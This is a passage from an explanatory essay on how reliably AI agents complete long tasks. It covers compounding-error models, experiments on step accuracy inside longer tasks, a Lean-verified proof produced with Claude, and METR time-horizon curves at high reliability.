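The result then depends on how $k$ grows with length. Arbuzov and colleagues suppose that it grows more slowly than $n$, or stops growing once the text has settled its main facts. But in the measurement they rely on most, about 9% of tokens in ordinary text depended on distant context, and they describe this share as stable. If it is, $k$ is proportional to $n$ and the decay is still exponential, only about eleven times slower. With an error rate of 1% on key tokens and zero on all others, a 9% share means that going from 1,000 tokens to 10,000 cuts the chance of a correct text from 40% to about 0.01%. If the number of key tokens instead grows with the square root of the length, the chance falls only from 73% to 37%. Arbuzov and colleagues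 acknowledge that nobody has yet measured $k$ and the two error rates together on one benchmark, so the gentler decline they predict is still a conjecture.

Varying the accuracy of the steps does not by itself raise the chance of finishing a task without an error. If 31 of 32 steps have an accuracy of 99.9% and the last has 70%, the average is about 99%, but the chance of getting all 32 right is 68%, slightly lower than the 72% if every step had the average accuracy. A long task is easier than the simple formula predicts only if the added steps are mostly easy.

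The assumption that errors are independent is easier to check against real results. On TheAgentCompany, the office-work benchmark that Krsteski and colleagues rescored, tasks had 3.1 checks on average and agents passed 34% of them. If the checks were independent and equally hard, agents would have fully completed about 4% of tasks, but they completed 15%. On WebArena-Pro, GPT-6.1 Sol passed 75% of criteria and completed 62% of tasks, compared with the 42% to 56% expected for tasks with two or three independent criteria. These comparisons are rough because the number of checks varies from task to task, but in both cases agents completed more tasks than independence would predict. Failures cluster in some runs and are absent from others, so a calculation from average step accuracy can underestimate the full-completion rate.

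Bunching of errors within a single run matters less. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that one wrong key token can set a model on a wrong course, which the rest of the text then follows fluently. The later errors affect partial credit, but a zero-failure task has already failed at the first wrong token. Step accuracy may also change during a run. Sinha and colleagues found that some models make more mistakes after seeing their own earlier ones.

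LeCun's argument depends most on the assumption that errors are permanent, which is partly built into the definition of $e$. A token takes the model out of the tree of correct answers only if no correct continuation is left. If the text may include a correction, a wrong sum halfway through doesn't take the model out of the tree, because the model can still say the sum was wrong and give the right one. The true value of $e$ could therefore be far lower than the rate of visible mistakes.

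Gwern, a writer on AI, argued in the discussion under *Contra LeCun on autoregressive LLMs are doomed* that a model that reasons in writing can produce a wrong estimate and later revise it, so the probability of error can go down as the text gets longer. Another commenter doubted that this solved the problem of compounding errors. Gwern's example shows that the model's current answer need not get steadily worse, but not that models notice their mistakes often enough to make long texts reliable.

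Miranda proposes a way to test this, by modelling the agent as either on or off the right track. Suppose it leaves the track with probability $a$ at each step and, once off it, returns with probability $r$. Over a long task, the chance of being on track settles at

$$\frac{r}{a+r}$$

and falls no further, however many steps follow. An agent that goes wrong on 5% of steps and has a 20% chance of recovering at each later step ends a 32-step task on track 80% of the time. Without recovery, the figure is 19%. Miranda's hypothesis is that a model paired with a checker, such as a program that accepts or rejects each step of a proof, will fit this curve better than LeCun's. The post sets out the experiment without reporting a result, and being back on track must mean that the agent has repaired the earlier damage as well as resumed good work.

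In a zero-failure task, $r$ is zero by definition, so the formula goes back to $(1-a)^n$. LeCun's assumption therefore describes an agent well if its first mistake sends money to the wrong account, but it is a poor description of a model that can still revise its draft.

### A proof of 17 million lines

Long machine-written mathematics challenges LeCun's argument more than any of these models do. On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, found with the company's AI, Claude. It was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, counts 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. With one fatal error per thousand lines, a text that long would contain about 17,000 fatal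 errors. To have even a 50% chance of containing none, it would need an error rate of about one per 25 million lines.

The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certifies that both the statement and the proof are correct. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, and several independent programs checked the reasoning. Rubinstein ran four more checks, which all finished without errors. These checks are much more complete than the test suites in METR's study of code changes.

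The line count overstates how many steps had to be right. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Alpöge wrote that most of the proof was probably unnecessary and joked about making it as long as possible. Five days after the release, lsernau posted a much shorter version, with 76,000 lines, in *grh-lean*, and Rubinstein checked that one too. Even at that length, a 50% chance of an error-free text would require no more than about one error in 110,000 lines.

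A finished proof resembles a zero-failure task because one invalid step that the conclusion depends on breaks it, but the process of writing a proof tolerates errors. Lean rejects a faulty step without doing any harm, and the author can try again as often as the budget allows. The released files contain only the final draft, so we can't tell from them how many earlier attempts failed. Claude also didn't work alone. Marcus (2026) stresses in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with the help of Claude!* that an exceptionally talented mathematician guided the work for months. The proof establishes that a system built around a language model can produce an enormous text with no fatal error. It doesn't provide an estimate of how often such a system would succeed on the first attempt, which is the rate needed to judge it on tasks that don't allow retries.

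In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun describes programs that generate many candidate answers and select the best as "no longer pure LLMs", and notes that a computer can run programs and check proofs. If adding a checker counts as a major redesign, the Riemann proof is consistent with the 2024 slide. But that reading makes the prediction much weaker, because it would no longer apply to a coding agent that runs tests on its own work. In remarks that Brown University (2026) reported in April, LeCun still regarded language models as essentially a dead end on the way to human-level intelligence, because they lack a model of how the world responds to actions. That objection would apply even if errors never compounded.

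## Whether a step gets harder inside a longer task

The formula $p^n$ uses the same per-step accuracy for tasks of every length. Testers usually measure that accuracy on short tasks, because they cost less to run, and extrapolate to long ones. If agents get the same step wrong more often in the middle of a long task, the extrapolation is too high, and short tests overstate success on long zero-failure tasks by more than $p^n$ predicts.

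To test whether a step gets harder inside a longer task, an experiment has to keep the step the same and change only the task around it. Sorting benchmark results by task length doesn't do this. On *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a benchmark of work across several computer applications, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 fully completed 20% to 24% of tasks under 45 minutes long, but no model fully completed more than 10% of those lasting 137 to 163 minutes. The longer tasks have more steps, and those steps may be harder even on their own, which could explain the drop.

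### Supplying the plan and the knowledge

Sinha and colleagues also ran their lookup-and-addition test over many turns, each with one equally simple step. Each turn named one word, and the model had to find that word's number in the table, add it to a running total and report the new total. The model was given the plan in the words and the knowledge in the table, so any failure came from carrying out the steps. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning.

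The test covered seven open models (models anyone can download) with 4 to 32 billion parameters, a rough measure of size. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. Yet even the best, Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. If a model's accuracy were the same on every turn, it would have to be about 95% or lower to produce that result. Accuracy on individual turns in fact fell as the turns went on.

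This fall can't be applied directly to zero-failure tasks, because Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the new number properly to its previous total, even if that total was wrong. Their accuracy at turn 50 therefore includes runs that went wrong at turn 10. Step accuracy in a zero-failure task counts only runs with no errors so far.

### Errors that follow errors

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of errors, then measured accuracy at turn 100. Even when the earlier answers contained no errors, models did worse at turn 100 than at the start, so length alone did some harm. Accuracy dropped further as the share of errors rose. The researchers use the term self-conditioning for a model's tendency to make more mistakes when its context contains its own earlier ones.

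Using larger models helped with only one of these problems. Three very large models from 2024 and 2025 (Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters) were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors, but their accuracy still fell as the share of past errors rose.

Only the clean-history result matters for a strict chain, and on this task that result favors large models. But self-conditioning can still affect a zero-failure task through mistakes that are harmless by themselves. For example, an agent preparing a payment might open the wrong customer's record, notice, and go back, but the wrong account number is still in its context when it fills in the form.

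Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in writing before they answer, did much better. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models' accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that the training may have made the models less likely to continue a pattern. The models may also approach each turn afresh because the software removes their reasoning from previous turns. Asking models to recheck their earlier totals did not solve the problem. Deleting older turns helped, but only because the model needs just the latest total.

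Some earlier errors can lower accuracy even in models that reason. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 11 reasoning models one or two failed attempts at the problem they were about to solve and told them to verify the attempts first. On ten hard contest problems, one failed attempt cut the accuracy of OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b from 52% to 18%. For GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, the change in accuracy across four contests ranged from a gain of about one point to a loss of six. Telling models that the attempt was wrong usually did not restore their accuracy. The failed attempts came from other models and addressed the same problem, so they were probably harder to ignore than an old running total.

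In Sinha and colleagues' test, the errors existed only in the conversation. An agent's errors can also be stored in a database, where editing the conversation doesn't fix them. In *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5 continue 319 half-finished planning tasks in which an agent had saved a wrong value. The models got 50% of the next two or three unfinished entries right, and these entries usually included the wrong value itself. A note that named the mistake and gave the correct value raised this to 66%, compared with 51% for an uninformative note. Rewriting the history so that the agent seemed to have saved the correct value lowered it to 44%. Removing an error from the history helps when the work itself is free of errors, but it can mislead an agent when the error is still in the database.

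### The same 24 steps at two lengths

The most direct test comes from Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. Each problem is a chain of small calculations,

$$x_k = a_k x_{k-1} + b_k,$$

where the model receives the starting value $x_0$ and two lists, one with the numbers $a_k$ and the other with the numbers $b_k$. It must output every $x_k$. All values stay between 0 and 9, so the arithmetic is easy. The 24-step version of a problem is exactly the first half of its 48-step version.

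In the pilot, Qwen3-8B attempted 100 problems eight times at each length, with reasoning on. It got the first 24 steps right in 697 of 800 short runs (87%) and 573 of 800 long runs (72%).

Because each problem appears at both lengths, an unlucky draw of harder problems for the long version can't explain the gap. Results were better in the short version for 65 problems, better in the long version for 17 and the same for 18. Zhao randomly flipped the sign of each problem's difference 20,000 times and estimated that, if length made no difference, an average gap this large would occur with a probability below one in 10,000.

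| Experiment | Model | Lengths | Loss on the shared steps, in percentage points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 15.5 (10.7 to 20.1) |
| Replication | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 14.0 (9.8 to 18.4) |
| Replication, less random output | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 12.8 (8.3 to 17.6) |
| Search for the cause | Qwen3-8B | 24 and 48 | 9.5 (5.1 to 14.1) |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 and 96 | 31.5 (26.0 to 36.7) |

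Zhao drew new problems for each experiment, except that the two replication rows share a set. Of the second model's 800 long runs, 69 gave no readable answer, and Zhao counted them as failures. Counting all 69 as correct would still leave a loss of at least 22.8 points.

The effect on full completion is much larger than the loss on the first 24 steps. Zhao's figures for the pilot imply that at most about 22% of the long runs got all 48 steps right, whereas squaring the short version's 87% would predict 76%. The later steps were not harder in themselves. When Zhao set steps 25 to 48 as a separate task, starting from the correct 24th value, the error rate returned to roughly that of a short task. An agent could restart this way on real work only if someone had verified the intermediate result.

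In the long version, the model has longer lists to read and more values to write than in the short one. Zhao separated these effects by giving the model the 48-entry lists but asking for only the first 24 values. On Qwen3-8B, the longer lists lowered the score by 11.5 points, and the longer request lowered it by 1.3, which is within the noise. An extra sentence needed for the comparison offset 3.3 points, leaving a total drop of 9.5. On gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists lowered the score by 16.9 points, about half of the total drop, and the longer request lowered it by 11.4.

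Those longer lists added only 144 tokens to the prompt, so the trouble models have with very long documents does not explain this result. Finding the 20th number may be harder in a list of 48 than in a list of 24. Another possible explanation is that the model wrote more when the lists were longer, and the experiment did not separate the two effects.

### Adding unrelated work

A step can also get harder when the rest of the task is unrelated to it. Li, Brockmoeller and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Tasks under Composition*, selected questions that a model had answered correctly in all three attempts, then put several into one prompt. Claude Opus 5's per-question accuracy fell by about 7 percentage points when it answered ten graduate-level science questions together.

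That loss would matter a great deal if every answer had to be right. If accuracy per question falls from 99% to 92% and errors are independent, the chance of answering all ten questions correctly falls from 90% to 43%.

Li and colleagues trace the loss to shorter reasoning. In the open models, the amount of reasoning per question shrank with the number of questions $k$ roughly as

$$\frac{T(k)}{T(1)} \approx k^{-0.54},$$

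where $T(k)$ is the number of reasoning tokens spent on one question in a prompt with $k$ of them. The exponent is the median across models and datasets. With ten questions, each gets about 29% of the reasoning it would get alone. Easy questions can spare it, but questions that need long reasoning often can't. On two sets of questions that take little reasoning, accuracy did not fall.

*Reasoning Shift* (Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev, 2026) found that models' reasoning on the same problem was up to 74% shorter when the problem came with irrelevant text, followed other tasks in a conversation or formed part of a larger task. The shorter reasoning also contained less double-checking. Long agent runs often involve all three conditions.

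Shorter reasoning can't be the whole explanation. In Zhao's chains, output per step rose from 144 to 195 tokens when the chain length doubled, yet accuracy on the shared steps still fell. The number of separate items also seems to matter. *Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (Chen, Pilehvar and Camacho-Collados, 2026) tested models on processing many items at once, such as classifying film reviews. Performance slipped slightly at about 20 to 100 items and collapsed beyond that, and the number of items had a stronger effect than the length of the text.

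### Steps that hold up and steps that do not

Accuracy on some steps holds up very well in long tasks. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) tested Qwen3-8B on a 400-step bookkeeping task with reasoning switched off and scored the parts of each step separately. For every record, the model had to write how many records it had processed so far, add two numbers, and flag the record if its code had appeared before.

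The model never got the count wrong in 8,000 steps, and its addition errors did not clearly increase, but its errors in spotting duplicate codes did. Seven of the 20 runs had their first such error in the first 200 steps, and 12 of the remaining 13 had one in the next 200. At the earlier rate, only four or five would have. Later in the task, the model was no worse at spotting a code from 5 or 40 steps back. But it missed codes from 150 or 300 steps back, which could only occur late in the task, and it increasingly flagged new codes as duplicates.

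Even the count was easily disrupted. When Serval inserted irrelevant text before every step, the model's count went wrong in all 20 runs. In another test, Serval replaced one of the model's own counts with a number ten too high, and the model continued from the wrong number in all 20 runs. Reminding the model of the true count before each message corrected the error within two steps.

The structure of a task also determines how much damage one error does. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) analysed 10,664 runs by nine models on four kinds of synthetic task, with 2 to 32 steps. A geometric decline in success, which $p^n$ predicts, fitted the results better than a straight line or a sudden threshold in 28 of the 36 combinations of model and task. Among the three tasks in which the model received its instructions one at a time, the decline was steepest in one that required a series of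 edits to a short string, where one wrong edit spoils everything after it. The decline was gentler in a task about account balances, where an error in one account does no harm if the final question concerns another.

In Mittal's fourth task, an agent had to follow a chain of links by inspecting one node at a time. Qwen2.5-72B succeeded every time at 2 and 4 steps, 87% of the time at 8 and 13% at 16. If each step had been as reliable in the 16-step task as in the 8-step one, the success rate at 16 would have been about 75%, the square of the 8-step rate. However, the percentages suggest only about 15 runs per result, and two small models did better at 16 steps than at 8.

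Some of Mittal's broader conclusions need more caution. Average accuracy per step fell from 58% in the first third of long runs to 44% in the last third, which Mittal interprets as accelerating degradation. But that average includes runs that had already gone off course, so it could fall even if the runs still on course stayed just as accurate. The study also projects 42% success on eight-step benchmarks, but its stated step accuracy of 61% would give 2%.

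Mittal also attributes the decline in success to the number of steps rather than the length of the context, because success declined faster when the agent kept only a shortened history. Sinha and colleagues, however, found that a shortened history helped. Both results could be right if Mittal's shortened version removed information that the agent still needed. Zhao's experiment, in which longer lists alone lowered accuracy, is better evidence on the effect of longer input.

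Even a fairly small model can sometimes complete a long chain of exact steps. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b compute MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 dependent tool calls. The tools did the arithmetic, but the model had to copy four large numbers correctly from one call to the next. Of the 34 runs that produced an answer, 21 were correct, which corresponds to a step accuracy of about 99.75%. Another 71 sessions ended without an answer. Some of those were abandoned development runs, so the true success rate is between 20% and 62%.

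Success collapsed when Pai and Xian removed the model's earlier reasoning from its context. Moving the same text from the model's separate reasoning channel into its visible messages did not help, and the model then usually failed within the first 12 to 24 calls. This need for earlier reasoning seems to conflict with the suggestion that Qwen3's reasoning models resisted old errors because their earlier reasoning was no longer in context. Perhaps a model needs its earlier reasoning when it has to carry intermediate results, but not when it can read the latest total in its context.

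A model's accuracy on short tasks poorly predicts its accuracy on a step inside a longer task when the step relies on information from much earlier in the task, when the model has to pick the right item from a growing collection, or when the step needs long reasoning and shares a prompt with other work. The prediction is more reliable when each step comes with everything it needs and earlier results have been checked.

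### From small open models to frontier models

Most of the carefully controlled evidence comes from small open models, and stronger models usually lose less. When Li and colleagues put six science questions in each prompt, without selecting for questions the model could already solve, a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy fell from 49% to 24%, while Claude Opus 5's fell only from 89.5% to 88.7%. The 15-point loss on Zhao's 24 easy calculations and the collapse of Mittal's older models at 16 steps are therefore poor forecasts for frontier models and current agents.

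But a stronger model may still have the same problem at longer lengths. Zhao had to double the lengths for gpt-oss-20b because in trial runs it always got the first 24 steps of a 48-step task right. At 96 steps, its loss was twice as large as Qwen3-8B's at 48. Two models are too few to establish a pattern, but Opus 5 lost 7 points on ten questions it could reliably answer individually, so it is unsafe to assume that frontier models are immune.

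None of these studies ran the paired-length test on a frontier model or on realistic agent work. Zhao's method would be fairly easy to add to a benchmark that already repeats its runs. The benchmark would need short and long versions of a task with the same opening steps, and a record of whether each run is still correct where the short version ends. Until someone runs this test on frontier agents, we don't know how much step accuracy they lose on longer tasks, and step accuracy measured on short tasks is best treated as an optimistic estimate for long ones.

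## What time horizons say about high reliability

The best-known measurements of frontier agents on long tasks come from METR, which records whether an agent finishes whole tasks rather than individual steps. It reports the length of task, measured by how long a human would take, that the agent would finish half the time. A 50% success rate is too low for most zero-failure work. Estimating the length of task an agent would finish 99% of the time requires extending METR's curve into a range where it has little data, and the estimate depends heavily on the choice of curve.

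### How METR measures a time horizon

METR first measures how long its tasks take professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years of experience on average. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, an average that is less affected by one very slow attempt than the ordinary mean. Nguyen and Fithian (2026) report in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* that METR typically collected about four attempts per task, but had no valid human times for 29% of its 228 tasks and used an expert's estimate for those. The shortest tasks, such as picking out the shell script from four file names, take seconds, and the longest take about 30 hours.

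Agents then attempt the same tasks, usually six to eight times each, and every run counts as a success or a failure. For tasks with graded scores, Kwa and colleagues set a pass mark at human level. On the eight-hour research tasks, for example, the pass mark is the average score of people who worked for seven to nine hours. Success on those tasks therefore means a good result, which may still contain mistakes.

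The next step is to fit a curve to each agent's results:

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}}.$$

Here $t$ is the human time of a task, $P(t)$ is the predicted success rate, $h$ is the 50% horizon and $\beta$ is the slope, which sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. This is a logistic curve in the logarithm of time, so statisticians call it log-logistic. Turning the formula round gives the horizon for any target success rate $s$:

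$$H_s = h\left(\frac{1}{s}-1\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

For an 80% target the bracket equals 1/4, so with a slope of 1 the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a ten-hour horizon does not mean that the agent works for ten hours.

### From two seconds to a working week

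In the 2025 paper that introduced the method, the 50% horizon was two seconds for GPT-2, a model from 2019, and 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3. These horizons had doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizons grew at almost the same pace but were four to six times shorter. Kwa and colleagues concluded that models which sometimes succeed on difficult tasks cannot reliably perform tasks of moderate length.

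The estimates have since become longer and less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6 a 50% horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. METR had few tasks that long, and for many of them it had only guessed how long a human would take. By May 2026, METR warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

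METR published its latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on November 20, 2026. Its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the new task set includes much longer tasks, that models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that horizons are doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

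If 80% horizons were still four to six times shorter than 50% horizons, a model with a 50% horizon of 40 hours would have an 80% horizon of about seven to ten hours. But the gap may now be larger. An analysis METR published in March 2026 implies an 80% horizon of a little over an hour for Opus 4.6, roughly a tenth of its 50% horizon.

### Three curves with the same 50% horizon

METR's curve is one of several that people have fitted to these results. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler one. Suppose that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute of human working time, given that it has not failed yet. In the language of survival analysis, the statistics of how long things last before they fail, its hazard rate is constant. Success then declines like a radioactive substance with half-life $h$:

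$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}.$$

This is the rule $p^n$ with minutes of human work in place of steps.

Gus Hamilton later fitted a Weibull curve, which engineers use for parts that wear in or wear out. It adds a shape $k$:

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^{k}}.$$

When $k=1$, this is Ord's curve. The implied hazard rate falls over time if $k$ is below 1 and rises if $k$ is above 1. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ for AI agents were mostly near 0.6.

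Here is what each curve implies for an agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours:

| Curve | 80% horizon | 90% horizon | 99% horizon | 99.9% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 3 h 13 min | 1 h 31 min | 9 min | 52 s |
| Log-logistic, slope 1 | 2 h 30 min | 1 h 7 min | 6 min | 36 s |
| Weibull, shape 0.6 | 1 h 31 min | 26 min | 31 s | 0.7 s |

The longest estimate is twice the shortest at 80% reliability and about 80 times the shortest at 99.9%. In all three, the 99% horizon is less than a sixtieth of the 50% horizon.

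Knowing the 80% horizon exactly would narrow the range of possible 99% horizons, but not to a single value. A Weibull curve of shape 0.82 has the same 50% and 80% horizons as the log-logistic curve in the table, but its 99% horizon is 3 minutes 23 seconds instead of 6 minutes. The slope matters even more. If the agent's 80% horizon is one-sixth of its 50% horizon instead of one-quarter, the log-logistic curve's 99% horizon drops from 6 minutes to about a minute and a half.

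These gaps look less dramatic when expressed as waiting times. If the curves keep their shape and horizons double every 3.6 months, the 99% horizon will reach ten hours about two years after the 50% horizon did under either of the first two curves, and about three years after under the Weibull curve. In 2025, when horizons were doubling every seven months, Ord estimated a lag of about four years for the constant-hazard curve. METR expects horizons at higher reliability to grow at a similar pace because the 50% and 80% horizons have, though this is weak evidence about the 99% horizon.

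### Why Ord changed position

Ord favoured a constant hazard rate because it fitted METR's results about as well as the log-logistic curve with one fewer parameter. It predicted that the 80% horizon would be 0.32 times as long as the 50% horizon. The measured ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 0.25 (15 minutes against 59), which Ord considered close enough given the noise. Ord took the fit as a hint that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them can end the attempt, and that agents were not very good at recovering from mistakes.

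In February 2026, Ord gave up that view in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because Hamilton's estimate of $k$ was statistically significantly below 1 for every model. The curve's shape had also changed little as models improved. Hamilton's curve gives higher success rates than the constant-hazard curve on tasks longer than an agent's 50% horizon, and lower rates on shorter tasks. Agents are highly reliable only on the shorter tasks, so Ord concluded that 99% horizons were probably shorter than the earlier essay had implied.

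It is unclear how much shorter the 99% horizon is. Hamilton found that the log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, and Ord says the log-logistic's 99% horizon is 20 times as long. (In the ten-hour example above, it is about 12 times as long.) Ord slightly favours the Weibull because he finds it more plausible in advance, but he calls 99% horizons "deeply uncertain". The Weibull's shape parameter is also somewhat uncertain. Zhao reports that Hamilton's range for the best models is 0.6 to 0.9. At 0.9, the ten-hour agent's 99% horizon would be over five minutes, ten times as long as at 0.6.

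The existing data aren't enough to choose between the Weibull and logistic curves. METR's March 2026 analysis refitted each curve with one group of related tasks left out, then tested the curve's predictions on that group. The Weibull curve and most versions of the logistic curve did about equally well. The best version gave every model the same slope, which suggests that differences in slope between models are mostly noise. An unusually short or long 80% horizon is therefore weak evidence about any one model.

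### Failures on very easy tasks

All three curves approach certain success as tasks get shorter. Real agents sometimes fail tasks that take a person a few seconds, and those failures can distort the fit. METR tested this by replacing every failure of Opus 4.6 on tasks under 15 minutes with a success. Although this improved the model's record, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while its 80% horizon almost doubled. This happened because one slope has to fit both short and long tasks. A few failures on very short tasks make the curve shallower, so it also declines more slowly on long tasks.

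For zero-failure work, those odd failures deserve more attention than the long tasks. One of METR's alternative curves multiplies the predicted success rate by 0.995, so an agent fails at least one run in 200, however short the task. METR based this figure loosely on research into how often people fail at trivial tasks. With that cap, the log-logistic curve with slope 1 gives the ten-hour agent a 99% horizon of about 3 minutes instead of 6. The agent has no 99.9% horizon, because its predicted success rate never exceeds 99.5%.

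The true ceiling for current agents might be higher or lower. A faulty task or grader produces the same pattern of results as an unreliable agent, and a few faulty tasks could change an estimate of the 99% time horizon. This is one reason METR does not publish one.

### Easy and hard tasks of the same length

Ord's 2026 title describes a hazard rate that declines "as a task goes on". But METR's curve compares different tasks and doesn't follow an agent from hour one to hour four of the same task. Differences between tasks of the same length (task heterogeneity) can alone produce a declining hazard rate on such a curve.

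Suppose half the tasks of every length are easy and half are hard. The agent has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work on an easy task and a 50% chance on a hard one. These chances don't change during a task.

| Task length | Success on easy tasks | Success on hard tasks | Average success | Apparent risk in the latest hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 90% | 50% | 70% | 30% |
| 2 hours | 81% | 25% | 53% | 24% |
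| 3 hours | 73% | 13% | 43% | 19% |
| 4 hours | 66% | 6% | 36% | 16% |

The last column comes from comparing each average with the one before it. The agent is no safer in hour four than in hour one, but it appears to get safer as it works because most of the four-hour tasks it completes are easy ones. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to the 2025 essay.

Zhao proves that any log-logistic curve with a slope of 1 or less, and any Weibull curve with a shape of 1 or less, can come from a mixture of tasks that each have a constant hazard rate. Either curve can also come from tasks whose hazard rate rises as the agent works, if the tasks differ enough from one another. More data of the same kind would not show which explanation is right, because even a perfectly measured curve is compatible with all of them. Most of METR's curves have a slope of 1 or less. In the current task set, only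 one of the 20 models that Zhao analysed had a slope above 1.

The averages in the table could come from an agent that always solves 70% of one-hour tasks and never solves the other 30%, always solves 53% of two-hour tasks and never solves the other 47%, and so on. This agent would have a very short 99% horizon, yet it would be perfectly predictable on any task it had already tried. Real agents are only partly this consistent. On tasks near its horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, never succeeded on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

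This criticism weakens the explanation more than it weakens Ord's practical conclusion. If the Weibull curve describes success across tasks, then 99% horizons across tasks are short, regardless of what happens within each task. But the curve is not evidence that an agent that has worked for three hours without failing is less likely to fail in the fourth.

Zhao reanalysed METR's results using the extra information in repeated runs of the same task. The main analyses found no clear evidence, for any model, that the hazard rate falls during a task. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, the estimates suggested that it rises. This interpretation assumes that the first hour of a long task is as hard as a one-hour task, but in Zhao's own experiments with chains of calculations, the equivalent assumption did not hold for steps inside a longer chain. METR's data record only the final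 result of each run, so they can't show whether risk grows during a task or long tasks are harder from the start.

Tasks of the same length also vary in difficulty, so the 80% horizon for a typical task differs from the one for the average over all tasks. Moss (2026), whose work Zhao summarises, gave each task its own difficulty in addition to its length, and the typical task's 80% horizon came out about ten times longer. The average success curve is flatter because some short tasks are unusually hard and some long ones unusually easy. The longer horizon applies when a job is known to be typical, but the average is the better guide for someone who picks jobs without knowing which are hard.

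Errors in the human times flatten the curve in a similar way. METR estimates that 80% of single human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. A task labelled as 15 minutes may need an hour, and the agent's failures on it then count as failures on a short task. METR's rough correction raises 80% horizons by about 20% and lowers the 50% horizons of frontier models by about 30%, though METR can't rule out that the errors have no effect. The true gap between 50% and 80% horizons is therefore probably somewhat smaller than the published figures imply.

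### Minutes are an uneven scale of difficulty

A 99% horizon also depends on the assumption that human time tracks difficulty for short tasks. Nguyen and Fithian checked this on 26 AI systems with item-response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. They related difficulty to human time with a spline, a flexible curve built from joined pieces. The curve could take any shape that never went down, so difficulty did not have to rise evenly with the logarithm of human time.

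The spline was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so within that range a task that takes a person ten times as long is hardly any harder for the AI systems. Elsewhere, the spline was close to a straight line. Raising a 50% horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The new curves predicted success on tasks left out of the fitting better than METR-style curves with a shared slope did, by all 12 measures that Nguyen and Fithian report, including those that test the 80% horizon.

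The frontier models' 50% horizons passed the flat range, where difficulty barely changes with task length, long ago, but their 99% horizons may be in it now. For the agent with a 50% horizon of ten hours, the constant-hazard curve gives a 99% horizon of 9 minutes and the log-logistic curve gives 6. In the flat range, a slight change in the agent's success rate, or in the target success rate, moves the horizon a long way. Two agents with reported 99% horizons of 5 and 20 minutes could therefore have almost the same ability.

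One way around the problem is to rate each system by its estimated ability, as an exam board does, instead of in minutes. Nguyen and Fithian calculated such ratings and found that, after rescaling, they nearly match METR's published horizons. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of ability even where its units are misleading. However, a rating doesn't translate into a task length, and to work out how often an agent would complete a particular task, one would still need to know that task's difficulty.

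### Repetitive work and repaired mistakes

Many zero-failure jobs are repetitive, and time horizons don't measure how reliably an agent can repeat a task. METR counts a task as long only if it can't easily be split into independent pieces, so a thousand one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Likewise, a clerk who spends a day making 200 payments is doing a few-minute task 200 times. An agent with a 99% success rate on each payment would finish the day without an error only 13% of the time, if the errors are independent, and a time horizon of eight hours or even a week wouldn't show this.

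Time horizons also count tasks on which the agent made mistakes and then fixed them. Kwa and colleagues read 31 failed runs by a 2023 version of GPT-4 and 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. The agent kept repeating an action that had already failed in 12 of the GPT-4 runs, compared with 2 of the o1 runs. The samples are small, and o1 was failing on harder tasks. Still, Kwa and colleagues say the ability to adapt to mistakes is one of the main reasons horizons have grown. That ability helps on zero-failure tasks only if the agent catches the error before it acts, and METR's curves cannot show how much of the growth in horizons comes from it.

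### People fail long tasks too

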